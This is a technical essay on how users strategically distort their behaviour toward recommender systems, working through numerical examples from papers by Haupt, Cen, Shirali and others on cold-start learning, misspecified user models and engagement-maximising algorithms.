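In a talk abstract from March 2023, Haupt and colleagues describe minority users who can't watch mainstream content without the algorithm suppressing the content that only they enjoy. Adding a third type of video is enough to produce this effect. Suppose majority, mainstream and minority videos each make up a third of the cold start, and *w* is again 1.8. The majority likes all majority videos, 90% of mainstream ones and no minority ones. The minority, now 45% of users, likes no majority videos and 90% of each of the other two types.

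There are two naive platform equilibria. They differ in what the platform recommends after each kind of record.

| What the user watched | Recommendation if the minority is honest | Recommendation if the minority avoids mainstream videos |
|---|---|---|
| Any majority video | Majority | Majority |
| Any minority video | Mainstream | Minority |
| Only mainstream videos | Mainstream | Majority |
| Nothing | Mainstream | Minority |

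If everyone is honest, the platform learns that mainstream videos are a safe choice, worth 0.9 to any user. Majority videos are worth 1 to majority users and nothing to the rest, so recommending them is better only when the platform is more than 90% sure that the user belongs to the majority. A single majority video in the user's record proves that they do. If the record contains no video of either group's own type, the probability that the user belongs to the majority is only about 54%, so the platform recommends mainstream content.

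A minority user then gets 1/3 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.6 from the cold start and 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 later, for a total of 2.22. A majority user gets 1/3 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.633 from the cold start. They watch at least one majority video with probability 28.3% and then get recommendations worth 1. Otherwise, they get mainstream content worth 0.9. The average is 0.928, which multiplied by 1.8 gives 1.671, for a total of 2.304.

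No user gains by distorting their behaviour. As long as minority users skip majority videos, which they dislike anyway, they get content worth 0.9 to them whatever else they do. Majority users would like the platform to recognise them more often, but they already watch every majority video they see. This equilibrium holds however patient users are. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because some of the tastes here are exactly 0 or 1. If minority users liked one majority video in a hundred, they would have a reason to skip it.

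Suppose that minority users watch no mainstream videos and watch the rest according to their true tastes. The naive platform concludes that they dislike mainstream content. Anyone who has watched only mainstream videos must then belong to the majority, so the platform recommends majority videos to them.

Blank records are a closer call. Minority users leave them with a probability of 74.1%, because they now watch only one type, and majority users with a probability of 53.1%. Out of every 100 users, about 33.3 are minority users with blank records and 29.2 are majority users with blank records. The platform compares its options by adding up how much it believes these people would like each type:

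- Minority videos: 33.3 × 0.9 = 30.0.
- Majority videos: 29.2 × 1 = 29.2.
- Mainstream videos, which it thinks only the majority likes: 29.2 × 0.9 = 26.3.

It therefore recommends minority videos. In reality, mainstream videos would please both groups and score 56.3, nearly twice as much as the platform's choice.

A minority user who avoids mainstream videos always gets minority recommendations. Their payoff is 0.3 from the cold start and 1.62 later, a total of 1.92. A minority user who goes back to watching mainstream videos honestly gains 0.3 at once, but the platform will take them for a majority user if they happen to watch a mainstream video and no minority one. This happens with probability 0.741 × 0.259, or 19.2%, and lowers their expected later payoff by 1.62 × 0.192 = 0.311. Their total is then about 1.91, so they do slightly better by continuing to avoid mainstream videos.

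Majority users get 0.633 from the cold start as before, but 53.1% of them leave a blank record and receive minority videos they dislike, so their average later payoff is 1.8 × 0.469 = 0.845. They could reduce this risk by watching every mainstream video, including those they dislike, but they would lose 0.033 and gain only 0.031.

| | Cold start | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, honest equilibrium | 0.600 | 1.620 | 2.220 |
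| Majority, honest equilibrium | 0.633 | 1.671 | 2.304 |
| Minority, avoidance equilibrium | 0.300 | 1.620 | 1.920 |
| Majority, avoidance equilibrium | 0.633 | 0.845 | 1.478 |

The average user's payoff falls from 2.27 to 1.68, a loss of about a quarter. The majority loses far more than the minority, although only the minority changed its behaviour. Minority users give up videos they like but keep their recommendations. Majority users lose because the platform can no longer safely choose content for users it has little data on. About 74% of all users get minority content, an extreme case of the lopsided errors that Haupt describes.

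Haupt and colleagues note that a platform facing users like these could do nearly as well as possible without personalising. Here, recommending mainstream content to everyone would give the minority 2.22 and the majority 2.25, so both groups would be much better off than in the avoidance equilibrium. Nobody would have a reason to distort their behaviour, because it would not affect later recommendations. But to choose this policy, the platform has to know that the minority likes mainstream content, which the minority's behaviour has hidden. The remedies proposed in the same paper, such as promising to ignore mainstream plays, face the same difficulty.

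The avoidance equilibrium is fairly fragile. With these tastes and exposures, it exists only if the minority is larger than about 44% of users and *w* is above about 1.74. If a smaller group avoided mainstream videos, the platform still wouldn't attribute blank records to that group, so its members have no reason to avoid them. If the cold start were three times as long, watching nothing mainstream would be stronger evidence of minority tastes, and a minority of 30% could sustain the equilibrium. But users would also give up more by avoiding mainstream videos, so *w* would have to be above about 4.1. The model therefore supports the claim that minorities may have to hide mainstream tastes, but for small minorities it does so only if users are quite patient.

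### The paper's own example

Haupt and colleagues illustrate avoidance with a similar example in their February 2023 paper, but the printed formula always gives the "minority" a share of more than half. The formula is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(1 − ε)/3)), where ε is below one quarter, and it gives 57% when ε is 0.1. Changing the sign of the exponent would reduce this to 43%, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

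The other error is that the minority's behaviour, as printed, isn't an equilibrium. In the example, minority users avoid mainstream content and consume everything of their own type, including items they dislike. But the stated policy recommends minority content to anyone who has consumed a minority item or has a blank record, so users who avoid mainstream and majority content will get it anyway. Consuming items they dislike lowers their payoff by ε/3 and gains them nothing. The example with a 45% minority keeps the idea and avoids both errors.

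Haupt and colleagues do not seem to have released a corrected version, and the paper's EconPapers entry, last updated in April 2026, still gives the 2023 abstract. Haupt's *Curriculum Vitæ* gives a different abstract, which adds that in some equilibria the minority does not under-consume universally liked content. This agrees with the two equilibria above, but it is a weaker claim than the original abstract might suggest, since it makes avoidance one of several possible outcomes.

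### Harm to other members of the same group

Minority users distort their consumption to help themselves, but Haupt and colleagues argue that this hurts other members of their group. In their theorem, one user distorts in the same way whatever the rest of the group does. That user is at least as well off when the others consume honestly, and the platform adapts to their honest consumption, as when the others distort too.

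On this argument, distortion gives the platform an exaggerated picture of the group. If every horror fan watches every horror film, the platform learns this pattern, and someone who watches only some of the films looks less like a horror fan. The proof covers populations with exactly two types of user, where a group that distorts can only move away from the other. With three groups, moving away from one could mean moving closer to another, so the argument no longer applies.

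The theorem can fail even with two groups. Suppose there are two content types, each making up half of the cold start, and *w* is 2.5. A 20% minority likes 80% of the second type and none of the first. The majority likes all of the first type and 40% of the second. If everyone is honest, one play of the second type is only weak evidence that a user is in the minority, because many majority users watch it too. The platform therefore recommends the second type only to people who have watched at least two such items and nothing of the first type. An honest minority user rarely meets this condition and gets a total of about 0.52.

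If all minority users watch everything of the second type, a single play is enough. The platform now expects more such plays from minority users and overestimates how much they like this content. Each minority user's payoff rises to about 1.09, and neither group gains by changing its behaviour. A minority user who watched everything while the rest of the group stayed honest would get only about 0.48. The others' exaggeration therefore more than doubles that user's payoff, which is the opposite of what the theorem states.

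The proof wrongly assumes that when a group consumes more, every record looks less typical of that group. This is true of blank records, but a record with one play can become more typical. If a group over-consumes only its favourite type, a naive platform is never less willing to recommend that type to its members. Blank records look less typical of them, but the platform also overestimates how much the group's members enjoy that type, which more than offsets the effect. The majority loses instead, with its average payoff in this example falling from about 3.18 to 3.04.

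Avoidance can harm the group in the way Haupt and colleagues have in mind. If minority users in the three-type example liked 89% of minority videos instead of 90%, mainstream videos would be their favourite by a small margin. They might still all avoid mainstream videos, and the platform would then recommend minority videos to them indefinitely. If the other members were honest, the platform would learn the group's real favourite and recommend it even to a member who still avoided it. The difference here is only 0.018 per user.

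A larger loss in that example arises because the other members' avoidance of mainstream videos gives each member a reason to avoid them too. In the original version, with both tastes at 90%, if only one minority user starts watching mainstream videos, that user's payoff drops from 1.92 to about 1.91. If the whole group did so and the platform adapted, each member would get 2.22.

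## Steering a platform whose model of users is too coarse

In the cold-start game, the platform learns about a user only once. Cen and colleagues (2023) study a platform that keeps learning forever but models only a few types of user. Someone who fits none of them can choose which type to imitate. This often gets them a better feed than consuming honestly would, and the platform may earn more too. But the imitation hurts the platform later, when it uses the data to predict what a new algorithm would do.

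### A game without a last round

In each round, the platform makes a *proposition* *Z*, such as recommending a film, and the user responds with a *behaviour* *B*, such as watching or ignoring it. The user gets a payoff *U(Z, B)* and the platform gets *V(Z, B)*. A proposition could also be a ride that Uber offers a driver, or a candidate that a hiring tool scores for an employer.

The platform has a *hypothesis class*, which is a finite list of user models. Each model gives the probability of every behaviour toward every item. The platform's belief *μ* assigns a weight to each model, and the weights add up to 1. After each response, the platform applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each model *q̂* by the probability that the model gave to what the user just did, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

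*new μ(q̂) is proportional to μ(q̂) × q̂(B | Z).*

An algorithm *p* turns the belief into the next recommendation. The platform commits to *p* and its hypothesis class before the first round. The user knows both and chooses a fixed strategy *q*, which gives the probability of each behaviour toward each item. If *q* isn't in the hypothesis class, the platform is *misspecified*.

Suppose the platform starts with equal weights on three user models. A horror fan watches 80% of horror films and no comedies, a comedy fan does the opposite, and an omnivore watches 80% of everything. If the user watches a horror film, the comedy fan's weight falls to zero, because a comedy fan never watches horror, and the other two models now have half the weight each. If the user then ignores a comedy, the horror fan's weight rises to about 83%, because a horror fan ignores every comedy and an omnivore ignores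 only 20% of them. A second ignored comedy raises it to about 96%.

A myopic user behaves in the same way under any algorithm. A strategic user thinks about where the platform's belief will end up. If it could end up in several places, they plan for the worst one. They choose *q* to maximise

*the minimum, over all beliefs μ on S(q), of E[U(Z, B) − λ d(Z)].*

Here *S(q)* is a set containing every model that the platform may still believe in the long run, and *d(Z)* measures how far the user's behaviour toward an item departs from honest behaviour. The constant λ is the effort of departing from honest behaviour. *E* averages over what the algorithm recommends at the belief *μ* and how the user responds.

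### Which user models survive

Cen and colleagues call *S(q)* a *globally stable set*. If the platform's initial belief gives every model some weight, all the weight ends up inside this set with probability 1. The whole hypothesis class is always such a set, but not a useful one. To find a smaller set, they use a method from *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021). The method repeatedly eliminates models that fit the user's behaviour worse than another model does.

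The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each thing the user does, divide its probability under the user's real strategy by its probability under the model, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms:

*KL(q, q̂; μ) = E[log(q(B | Z) / q̂(B | Z))].*

It is zero for a perfect model and infinite for a model that rules out something the user actually does.

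The fit depends on what the platform shows, and this depends on what it believes. A model might fit well on horror films and badly on comedies. The method therefore eliminates a model only if one particular rival fits better at every belief the platform could hold. Once it is gone, fewer beliefs are possible, and another model may now be worse than a rival at all of them. For any set of models *M*, let

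*R(M) = the models in M that no single rival in M beats at every belief over M.*

Applying *R* repeatedly to the hypothesis class leaves the set *S(q)*. Often only one model remains, and the platform becomes certain of it even if it is wrong.

Sometimes the platform's belief never settles. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a fair coin and an observer who thinks it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Both hypotheses fit equally badly, so the observer swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other. A user facing a platform like this can't count on either belief, so the model assumes the user plans for the worst case.

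KL divergence can also be too crude to predict where a learner's beliefs will end up if it gets less and less evidence as it becomes more confident. Frick and colleagues show that in such cases even a tiny error in the learner's model can make its beliefs badly wrong. A recommender that gradually stopped showing comedies to people it took for horror fans might have this problem. Cen and colleagues avoid it in their film example by having the platform occasionally recommend a random item.

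### Ten films and one awkward comedy

Suppose the catalogue has five horror films and five comedies, and a user likes four of the horror films and one of the comedies. Watching a film is worth 1 to the user if they like it and −1 if they don't, and ignoring it is worth 0. The platform earns 1 whenever the user watches a film. It has the three user models described above and recommends films in proportion to the chance that the user will watch them, apart from a few random recommendations.

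The table gives the KL divergence for each model and type of film. Smaller numbers mean a better fit.

| User model | Horror films | Comedies, if the user watches the one they like | Comedies, if the user ignores all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fan | 0.50 | infinite | 0 |
| Comedy fan | infinite | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Omnivore | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.61 |

An honest user eventually watches the one comedy they like, so the platform rules out the horror-fan type. It settles on the omnivore type and recommends all ten films equally often. The user likes half of them and gets an average of 0.5 per recommendation. If the user ignores that comedy, the horror-fan type fits best, and the platform recommends only horror films, apart from its random recommendations. The user likes four of the five horror films and gets about 0.8 per recommendation.

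This reduces the user's long-run payoff very little because the platform hardly ever offers the comedy again. If 5% of recommendations are random, the comedy comes up once in 200 recommendations, and the user's payoff is 0.78. More generally, a user who likes films in both categories, but a larger share of one than of the other, does better by ignoring the weaker category, as long as random recommendations are rare enough. A user whose favourites are all in one category has no reason to distort their behaviour.

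The example depends on how strict the user models are. Watching a single comedy, even by accident, permanently rules out the horror-fan model. If that model allowed more than about a 0.13% chance of watching any given comedy, it would fit the honest user better than the omnivore model does. With a 5% chance, this user would get about 0.76 per recommendation by being honest. But someone who liked two of the comedies would still look like an omnivore, and would get 0.6 by being honest and 0.76 by ignoring one of them. More forgiving models therefore reduce, but don't eliminate, the number of users with a reason to distort their behavior. Cen and colleagues' general results don't rely on this strictness, because they assume that no model rules out anything a user might do.

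### When the platform gains as well

The platform gains from being misled in the ten-film example, because the honest user watches half of what it recommends and the strategic user watches 80%. The platform gets 1 for every film watched, while the user gets 1 for each liked film they watch and loses 1 for each disliked one, so the platform's payoff is always at least as high as the user's. The two payoffs are equal when the user is honest, since an honest user never watches a film they dislike. A strategic user distorts their choices only if doing so raises their own payoff, so the platform gets at least as much from a strategic user as from an honest one.

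Cen and colleagues extend this to two more general cases. The platform never loses from strategic behaviour if it has exactly the same payoff as the user, or if both care about the amount of engagement and differ only in that the user counts engagement with some items as bad. As printed, the second result omits a necessary condition, that ignoring an item must be worth nothing.

When a platform's model of users is too coarse, strategic behaviour can be seen as a form of coordination. A myopic user best responds to a platform that might hold any beliefs. A strategic user knows which beliefs their behaviour can produce and acts to produce one that suits them. That belief also suits a platform with similar interests.

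This alignment breaks easily. Suppose comedies carry more advertising, so the platform earns more from them than from horror films. It still earns 0.8 per recommendation from the strategic user, who watches only horror. The honest user brings in 0.4 from horror films plus 0.1 times the value of a comedy. If a comedy is worth more than four times as much as a horror film, the platform prefers the honest user.

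### A new algorithm and a wrong forecast

These gains are calculated for a platform that never changes its algorithm. Real platforms keep trying new algorithms, and they want to predict how each will perform before using it. The obvious method is to take the user model the platform has settled on and calculate what the modeled user would do under the new algorithm. Cen and colleagues show that this method can make a good change look bad.

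Suppose a catalogue has four horror films and four comedies, and a user likes three of the horror films and two of the comedies. The platform's model assumes that users watch 75% of the recommended films in a genre they like, and 5% of recommendations are random. The user ignores all comedies to look like a horror fan, and watches about 73% of the films the platform recommends. The model predicts the same figure, so the platform has no sign that anything is wrong.

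Now the platform considers reducing the weight of films it has flagged as toxic by a factor of 100. The flagged films are the three horror films the user likes and the two comedies they dislike. The platform models the user as a horror fan who will watch the remaining horror film as readily as any other, and predicts that the share of recommendations they watch will fall slightly, to 71%. But the user dislikes that film, so after the change they gain nothing by looking like a horror fan. They start ignoring horror films and watching the two comedies they like. The platform switches to its comedy-fan model and recommends mostly those two, and the user watches 98% of its recommendations.

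Part of this error comes from the coarse models and would occur with honest users too. The platform would take an honest user for an omnivore and predict that they would watch 75% of recommendations under the new algorithm, when they would watch 67%. The strategic user makes the error much larger because their record contains no evidence that they like any comedies. The change is also drastic, since it removes nearly all the horror films the user likes.

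### The same failure after a tiny change

A platform might hope to avoid such errors by using better models and making smaller changes. Cen and colleagues prove that this may not be enough. They give the platform a huge list of models that comes close to matching any possible behaviour toward every item. They then show that there is an algorithm as similar as one likes to the current one, and a user, for which the platform's forecast is wrong by at least about

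*√(ζ² − 4(β − α)).*

Here *ζ* is the largest difference between the payoffs the platform could predict for any two of its user models, and *α* and *β* bound how much the variance of its payoff can differ across beliefs and behaviours. If the variance is always about the same, the error can be nearly as large as *ζ*. But the result guarantees nothing for a platform that earns 1 per click. The variance is then 0 if the user never clicks and 1/4 if they click half the time, so the expression under the root is never positive.

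The user in the proof also has very odd preferences. They want the platform's earnings to be as far as possible from some middling figure, in either direction. If that figure is chosen so that very high and very low earnings suit them equally well, a tiny change in the algorithm makes them switch from one to the other.

A more ordinary listener can be in the same position. Suppose a song by one folk singer is worth 1 to the listener, a song by one jazz singer is worth 0.99, and everything else is worth 0. The platform earns 1 when the listener plays the folk singer and 0.1 when they play the jazz singer. It learns exactly how often the listener plays each singer and recommends singers in that proportion. The new algorithm replaces 3% of the recommendations of the folk singer with music the listener skips.

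| What the listener plays | Listener's payoff, old algorithm | Listener's payoff, new algorithm | Platform's payoff, old algorithm | Platform's payoff, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the folk singer | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.535 |
| Only the jazz singer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the old algorithm, a strategic listener plays only the folk singer. The platform expects this to continue after the change, so it predicts that it will earn 0.97. But under the new algorithm, the listener does slightly better by playing only the jazz singer, so the platform earns 0.10. A myopic listener plays both singers under either algorithm, and the platform correctly predicts that it will earn 0.535.

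This could not happen if the listener and the platform had the same payoff. Replacing at most 3% of recommendations changes the payoff from any fixed behaviour by at most 0.03, so the best payoff the listener can reach also changes by at most 0.03. The platform's forecast would be wrong by no more than 0.06. Aligned payoffs therefore limit the forecast error that small changes can cause, and they also let the platform gain from strategic users.

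For myopic users, Cen and colleagues prove that forecasts become arbitrarily accurate when the list of models is fine enough and the new algorithm responds smoothly to changes in belief. The guarantee is impractical. With two behaviours and a fairly smooth algorithm, an error below 0.1 requires a grid with steps of about 0.0006, which by the paper's count is about 10^65 models for just ten films. But it shows that the remaining error comes from the platform's models and that the platform can reduce it by improving them, which doesn't fix the problem when users are strategic.

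### How a richer set of models can do harm

Adding user models can even make the platform worse off. Suppose a user likes two of the five horror films and one of the five comedies, and the users in the platform's three models now watch 90% of what they like. If this user behaves honestly, they look like an omnivore and get a payoff of 0.3 per recommendation. If they ignore the comedy, they look like a horror fan and get 0.4. The platform's payoff is the same as the user's in each case.

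Some users watch little of what the platform offers, so it then adds a fourth model, a picky viewer who watches 20% of everything. A person who watches two in five horror films and no comedies now looks more like a picky viewer than like a horror fan who watches 90% of horror films. The platform recommends all ten films equally often to picky viewers, so ignoring the comedies no longer gets that person a horror feed.

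To look like a horror fan again, the user would have to watch at least 58% of horror films, including some they dislike, and their payoff would fall to about 0.22. Honest behavior now gives them a higher payoff, 0.3. The platform's payoff also falls, from 0.4 to 0.3, because the new model removes the user's means of steering the platform. Cen and colleagues' proof uses similar reasoning and requires that a user who fits the new model watch less than users who fit the existing ones, although the printed condition is reversed.

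If the platform had instead added a model in which the user watches exactly the three films they like, it would have recommended those films and both payoffs would have risen to nearly 1. The harm comes from a model that fits the user's distorted behaviour better but leads to a worse feed.

In the more general version of this result, the user starts out honest. The platform has only one model, so it makes the same recommendations whatever the user does, and the user happens to like them. The platform then adds a model that fits honest behaviour better but produces a feed the user hates. The user starts to distort their behaviour to avoid that feed, which lowers the platform's payoff because the platform does best when the user is honest. Cen and colleagues admit that this example is contrived. Both examples depend on the user wanting the platform to misread them.

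Cen and colleagues say that a richer hypothesis class never hurts the platform if users are myopic. This follows directly from their assumption that adding models never lowers the platform's payoff as long as the user's behaviour stays fixed, because a myopic user's behaviour is always fixed.

The assumption fails in the paper's own film setting. Consider a myopic user who likes two horror films and no comedies. Before the platform adds the picky viewer to its models, it correctly takes this person for a horror fan and earns 0.4. Afterward, it takes them for a picky viewer, recommends everything equally often and earns 0.2. A better statistical fit therefore doesn't guarantee better recommendations, even for honest users. Strategic users are only one reason for the platform to be careful about adding models.

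### What if users don't know the algorithm?

In the ten-film example, the user has to know that the platform sorts films into horror and comedy and that one comedy would count against them. Cen and colleagues expect less knowledgeable users to make matters worse. That may be right about distortion based on mistaken theories, but it seems unlikely to hold for the result about tiny changes, which requires users to notice the change.

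Economists have had a similar argument about government policy. According to the Lucas critique, forecasts based on past data fail because people notice that the policy has changed and adjust their behaviour. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes the usual reply that people would take a long time to notice a sufficiently modest change, so the old data remain a good guide in the meantime. *No data?* (2020), which designs a recommender for car shoppers, similarly assumes that they will behave the same way under a new recommender, partly because such a change is hard for them to detect.

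In the singer example, the listener gains only 0.02 by switching to jazz, while the platform loses 0.87. The smaller the change in the algorithm, the less the listener can gain by responding to it. A listener who didn't notice, or didn't think it was worth responding, would behave as before, and the platform's forecast would be right. Large changes, like the one that hid the user's favourite horror films, are a more realistic danger because users have much more to gain by adapting.

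### One user, and no hurry

The model also covers only one user at a time, which makes small changes appear to have a larger effect than they would across a population. Suppose the jazz singer's value to listeners is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 times the folk singer's. When the platform replaces 3% of the folk singer's recommendations, only the 3% of listeners who were close to indifferent switch to jazz. The platform predicts average earnings of 0.535 and gets about 0.51. The error would be large only if many listeners were close to indifferent or all followed the same advice.

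On a real platform, one person's behaviour also affects what others see, and the platform may revise its user models using everyone's data. The 2023 model leaves out both effects. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by contrast, users distort their ratings to benefit other people.

The lack of discounting matters less in the film example. A user who ignores the comedy when it first appears loses 1 but gets 0.3 more from each later recommendation. If the platform settles on a model immediately, this is worthwhile for anyone with a discount factor above about 0.77, or an effective horizon of a little over four films. In a large catalogue, a user might have to ignore many good films before the platform's belief changed, and would need more patience. The long-run payoff leaves out these early losses. Cen and colleagues replaced that payoff with the user's total payoff over a fixed number of steps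 in their music-player experiment.

### Forecasting when users adapt

A platform could try to work out what each user wants and calculate how they would respond to any new algorithm. Cen and colleagues think this is unrealistic for platforms like social media feeds, because users differ greatly and there are countless possible feeds. They would rather platforms used algorithms that give users no reason to distort their behavior. Researchers have also tried to make forecasts more reliable when people do adapt.

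One approach is to observe people before they adapt. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that wants to evaluate a new lending rule with data from the old one. Two applicants with different finances may change their savings or debts until their applications look the same. If the bank publishes its rule in advance, it sees only the final applications and can't tell these people apart. In the proposed method, the bank first receives an application and, if it rejects the person, suggests several specific changes they could make before reapplying. The bank then knows where each person started and how they responded, and can estimate how hard people find it to change.

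This requires the strong assumptions that applicants consider only the suggested changes and that the bank knows how burdensome each change is, except for a personal factor that follows a log-normal distribution. Listeners are also harder to observe before they adapt, since most people already expect a music service to learn from what they play. Listening in a private mode might come closest to unadapted behavior.

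*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes training a neural network on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences and behaviour before it is deployed. This is a different problem from users hiding what they like. If a strategic user has ignored every comedy under the old algorithm, their history gives the network no direct evidence that they would watch comedies under a new one.

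The platform could also run an A/B test, giving the new algorithm to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with a control group. This would show how people behave under the new algorithm, but recommenders can distort the results even when nobody is strategic. Zheng and Zhao (2025) warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that a new model often looks worse than it is, because the existing system has shaped the data and the new one gets only a small share of users to learn from.

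The two groups can also affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a case where people in the control group start consuming more recent content even though their own algorithm hasn't changed. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data prevents this, but leaves both with less data.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform, which ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign revealed that users had a strong appetite for the content it promoted. The recommender learned from this and changed what it showed after the campaign ended, reinforcing the habits the campaign was meant to weaken. This can happen even when users aren't strategic.

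Strategic users in the test group can't adapt to the new algorithm until they notice the change and work out what the algorithm now responds to. A short test may therefore measure their behavior while they are still trying to steer the old algorithm.

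## How far ahead a user must look to redirect an engagement-maximising algorithm

The platform that Shirali studies, unlike the one in the ten-film example, earns more from content the user finds less rewarding. The listener who wants calm music while working, for example, keeps listening longer when a distracting favourite singer comes on, which brings the platform more advertising revenue. They can get calm music by rejecting the singer's songs, but they give up some enjoyment to do it. Shirali works out how many steps ahead they must look for rejecting the songs to be worthwhile, and calls this number the *burden of alignment*.

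### A user with two sides

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who finishes most of a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who took this for enjoyment would refill the bowl, although the guest might want it moved out of reach. The paper's model splits a user into a deliberate side ("system 2"), which decides whether to open an app, and an impulsive side ("system 1"), which sometimes goes on to the next item before the deliberate side can stop it.

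After each item, the deliberate side is still interested with probability *q*. The impulsive side carries on automatically with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *moreishness* of the content. An item is worth *v* on average to the deliberate side while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Every item also takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. The expected results are

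*utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

*session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).*

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses invented numbers, with *v* at 1.5, *W* at 1 and the wanted part lasting ten items.

| Moreishness | Unwanted items | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
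| 0.9 | 9, if they visited | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest session, 15 items, comes where the user's utility reaches zero. But better content can also lengthen sessions. If the wanted part grew to 14 items and nothing was moreish, the user would get a utility of 7, while the 14-item session in the table gives only 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart, even if it wants to make its users happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume it does.

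Shirali keeps the two sides but assumes a platform that pursues engagement for its own sake and adapts its recommendations during the session. The deliberate side therefore has a reason to refuse particular items, as well as a choice about whether to visit.

### The listener and the platform

There are two kinds of item, *a* (the singer) and *b* (calm music). All users engage with *a* for longer than with *b* when they accept it. Users are either calm listeners, who find *b* more rewarding, or fans, who find *a* more rewarding. A person can be a calm listener at work and a fan in the evening, but doesn't change during a session.

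At each step the platform recommends an item, the user's deliberate side accepts or refuses it, and the impulsive side determines how long the engagement lasts. All the songs that play automatically after the user accepts count as one engagement. Its average length is *L(a)* or *L(b)*, and the user's total reward from it is *r(a)* or *r(b)*, depending on the item. Refusing gives a reward of zero. Calm listeners always accept calm music, and they choose the probability *f* of accepting the singer.

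The platform knows what share of users belongs to each type and how each type behaves. After every acceptance or refusal, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the current user. To keep the model simple, Shirali assumes that the platform ignores how long each engagement lasted when it makes this update. The platform maximises the total length of engagement, with a discount factor *γ_A* for later steps.

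### Why the users move first

In Shirali's model, users move first by committing to a pattern of accepting and refusing recommendations, which could give them an advantage. Shirali cites Hébert and Zhong, who show that when the recommender moves first and maximises engagement, users may in the worst case get nothing useful.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the side that adapts more slowly becomes the leader. If a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, a spammer who wants next week's emails to get through has to consider how the filter will react to them, because today's filter will soon be gone. If the filter stayed in place for months, the spammers would adapt to it. They prove that, under certain conditions, when both sides learn, they reach the equilibrium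 in which the slower side leads. They also mention ride-share drivers who log off together to create a shortage and return when the pricing algorithm has raised fares.

By this argument, listeners with settled habits could well lead a recommender that retrains every day. The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues fits this description, since the platform moved whole categories of content up or down in people's feeds after their behaviour changed. But Shirali's listeners, like the drivers, have to act together. The model treats each type as a single player, so calm listeners decide as a group whether to refuse the singer. If all of them currently accept the singer, no type in the algorithm's model ever refuses, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the algorithm would infer from one person's refusal.

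### What the algorithm plays first

Fans never refuse the singer, so a single refusal shows that the user is a calm listener. The algorithm then plays calm music for the rest of the session, provided that calm listeners refuse the singer often enough for calm music to yield more engagement. The only remaining decision is which item to play first.

Suppose that the user is a calm listener. If the algorithm opens with calm music, it gets *L(b)* at every step. If it opens with the singer, it gets *f L(a)* on average at the first step. With probability *f*, it is then in the same position one step later, and otherwise it switches to calm music. Comparing the two discounted sums gives the extra engagement from opening with the singer:

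*h = (f L(a) − L(b)) / (1 − γ_A f).*

For a fan who accepts everything, the algorithm would never learn that it should switch, so the extra engagement is (*L(a)* − *L(b)*)/(1 − *γ_A*). Shirali proves that the algorithm multiplies each type's *h* by the probability *λ* that the user belongs to that type, adds up the results, and recommends the singer whenever the total is at least zero:

*the sum over all types of λ h ≥ 0.*

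This rule is linear because each type's contribution is proportional to the algorithm's belief in that type and doesn't depend on how the other types behave. The algorithm applies the same rule at every later step, with updated beliefs.

Suppose people listen to ten songs on average when they accept the singer and five when they accept calm music, and *γ_A* is 0.9. A fan contributes 50 to the case for the singer. A calm listener who always refuses the singer contributes −5, because the algorithm wastes only one recommendation on them before it switches. One who accepts the singer 40% of the time contributes only about −1.6. If they accepted at least half the time, they would not count against the singer at all, since the singer would then bring in at least five songs per recommendation.

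### When a group can steer the algorithm

Let *λ* now be the share of calm listeners, and let *m*, the margin, be the total contribution of everyone else. Calm listeners can make the algorithm open with calm music if they choose an *f* for which

*λ L(b) − m − f (λ L(a) − γ_A m) ≥ 0.*

Shirali's *steerable set* consists of the values of *f* that satisfy this condition and are low enough to discourage the singer at all. The set is non-empty exactly when *λ L(b)* is at least *m*, which means that complete refusal would be enough. Otherwise, the algorithm opens with the singer whatever calm listeners do.

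In the numerical example, complete refusal contributes −5*λ* and the fans contribute 50(1 − *λ*), so calm listeners have to make up at least about 91% of users. If they make up 95%, they can accept the singer up to 31% of the time and still get calm music first. The fans then have to refuse calm music to get the singer.

In this example, a more far-sighted algorithm is much harder for calm listeners to steer. They need to be 67% of users if *γ_A* is 0.5 and 99% if it is 0.99. With more foresight, the algorithm includes many more steps when calculating the engagement it would lose by playing calm music to fans, while one refusal still loses it only five songs. Shirali writes that foresight makes steering easier when the margin is against calm listeners, because even slight refusal influences a far-sighted algorithm. This is true if the margin stays the same, but the margin also depends on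 the algorithm's foresight.

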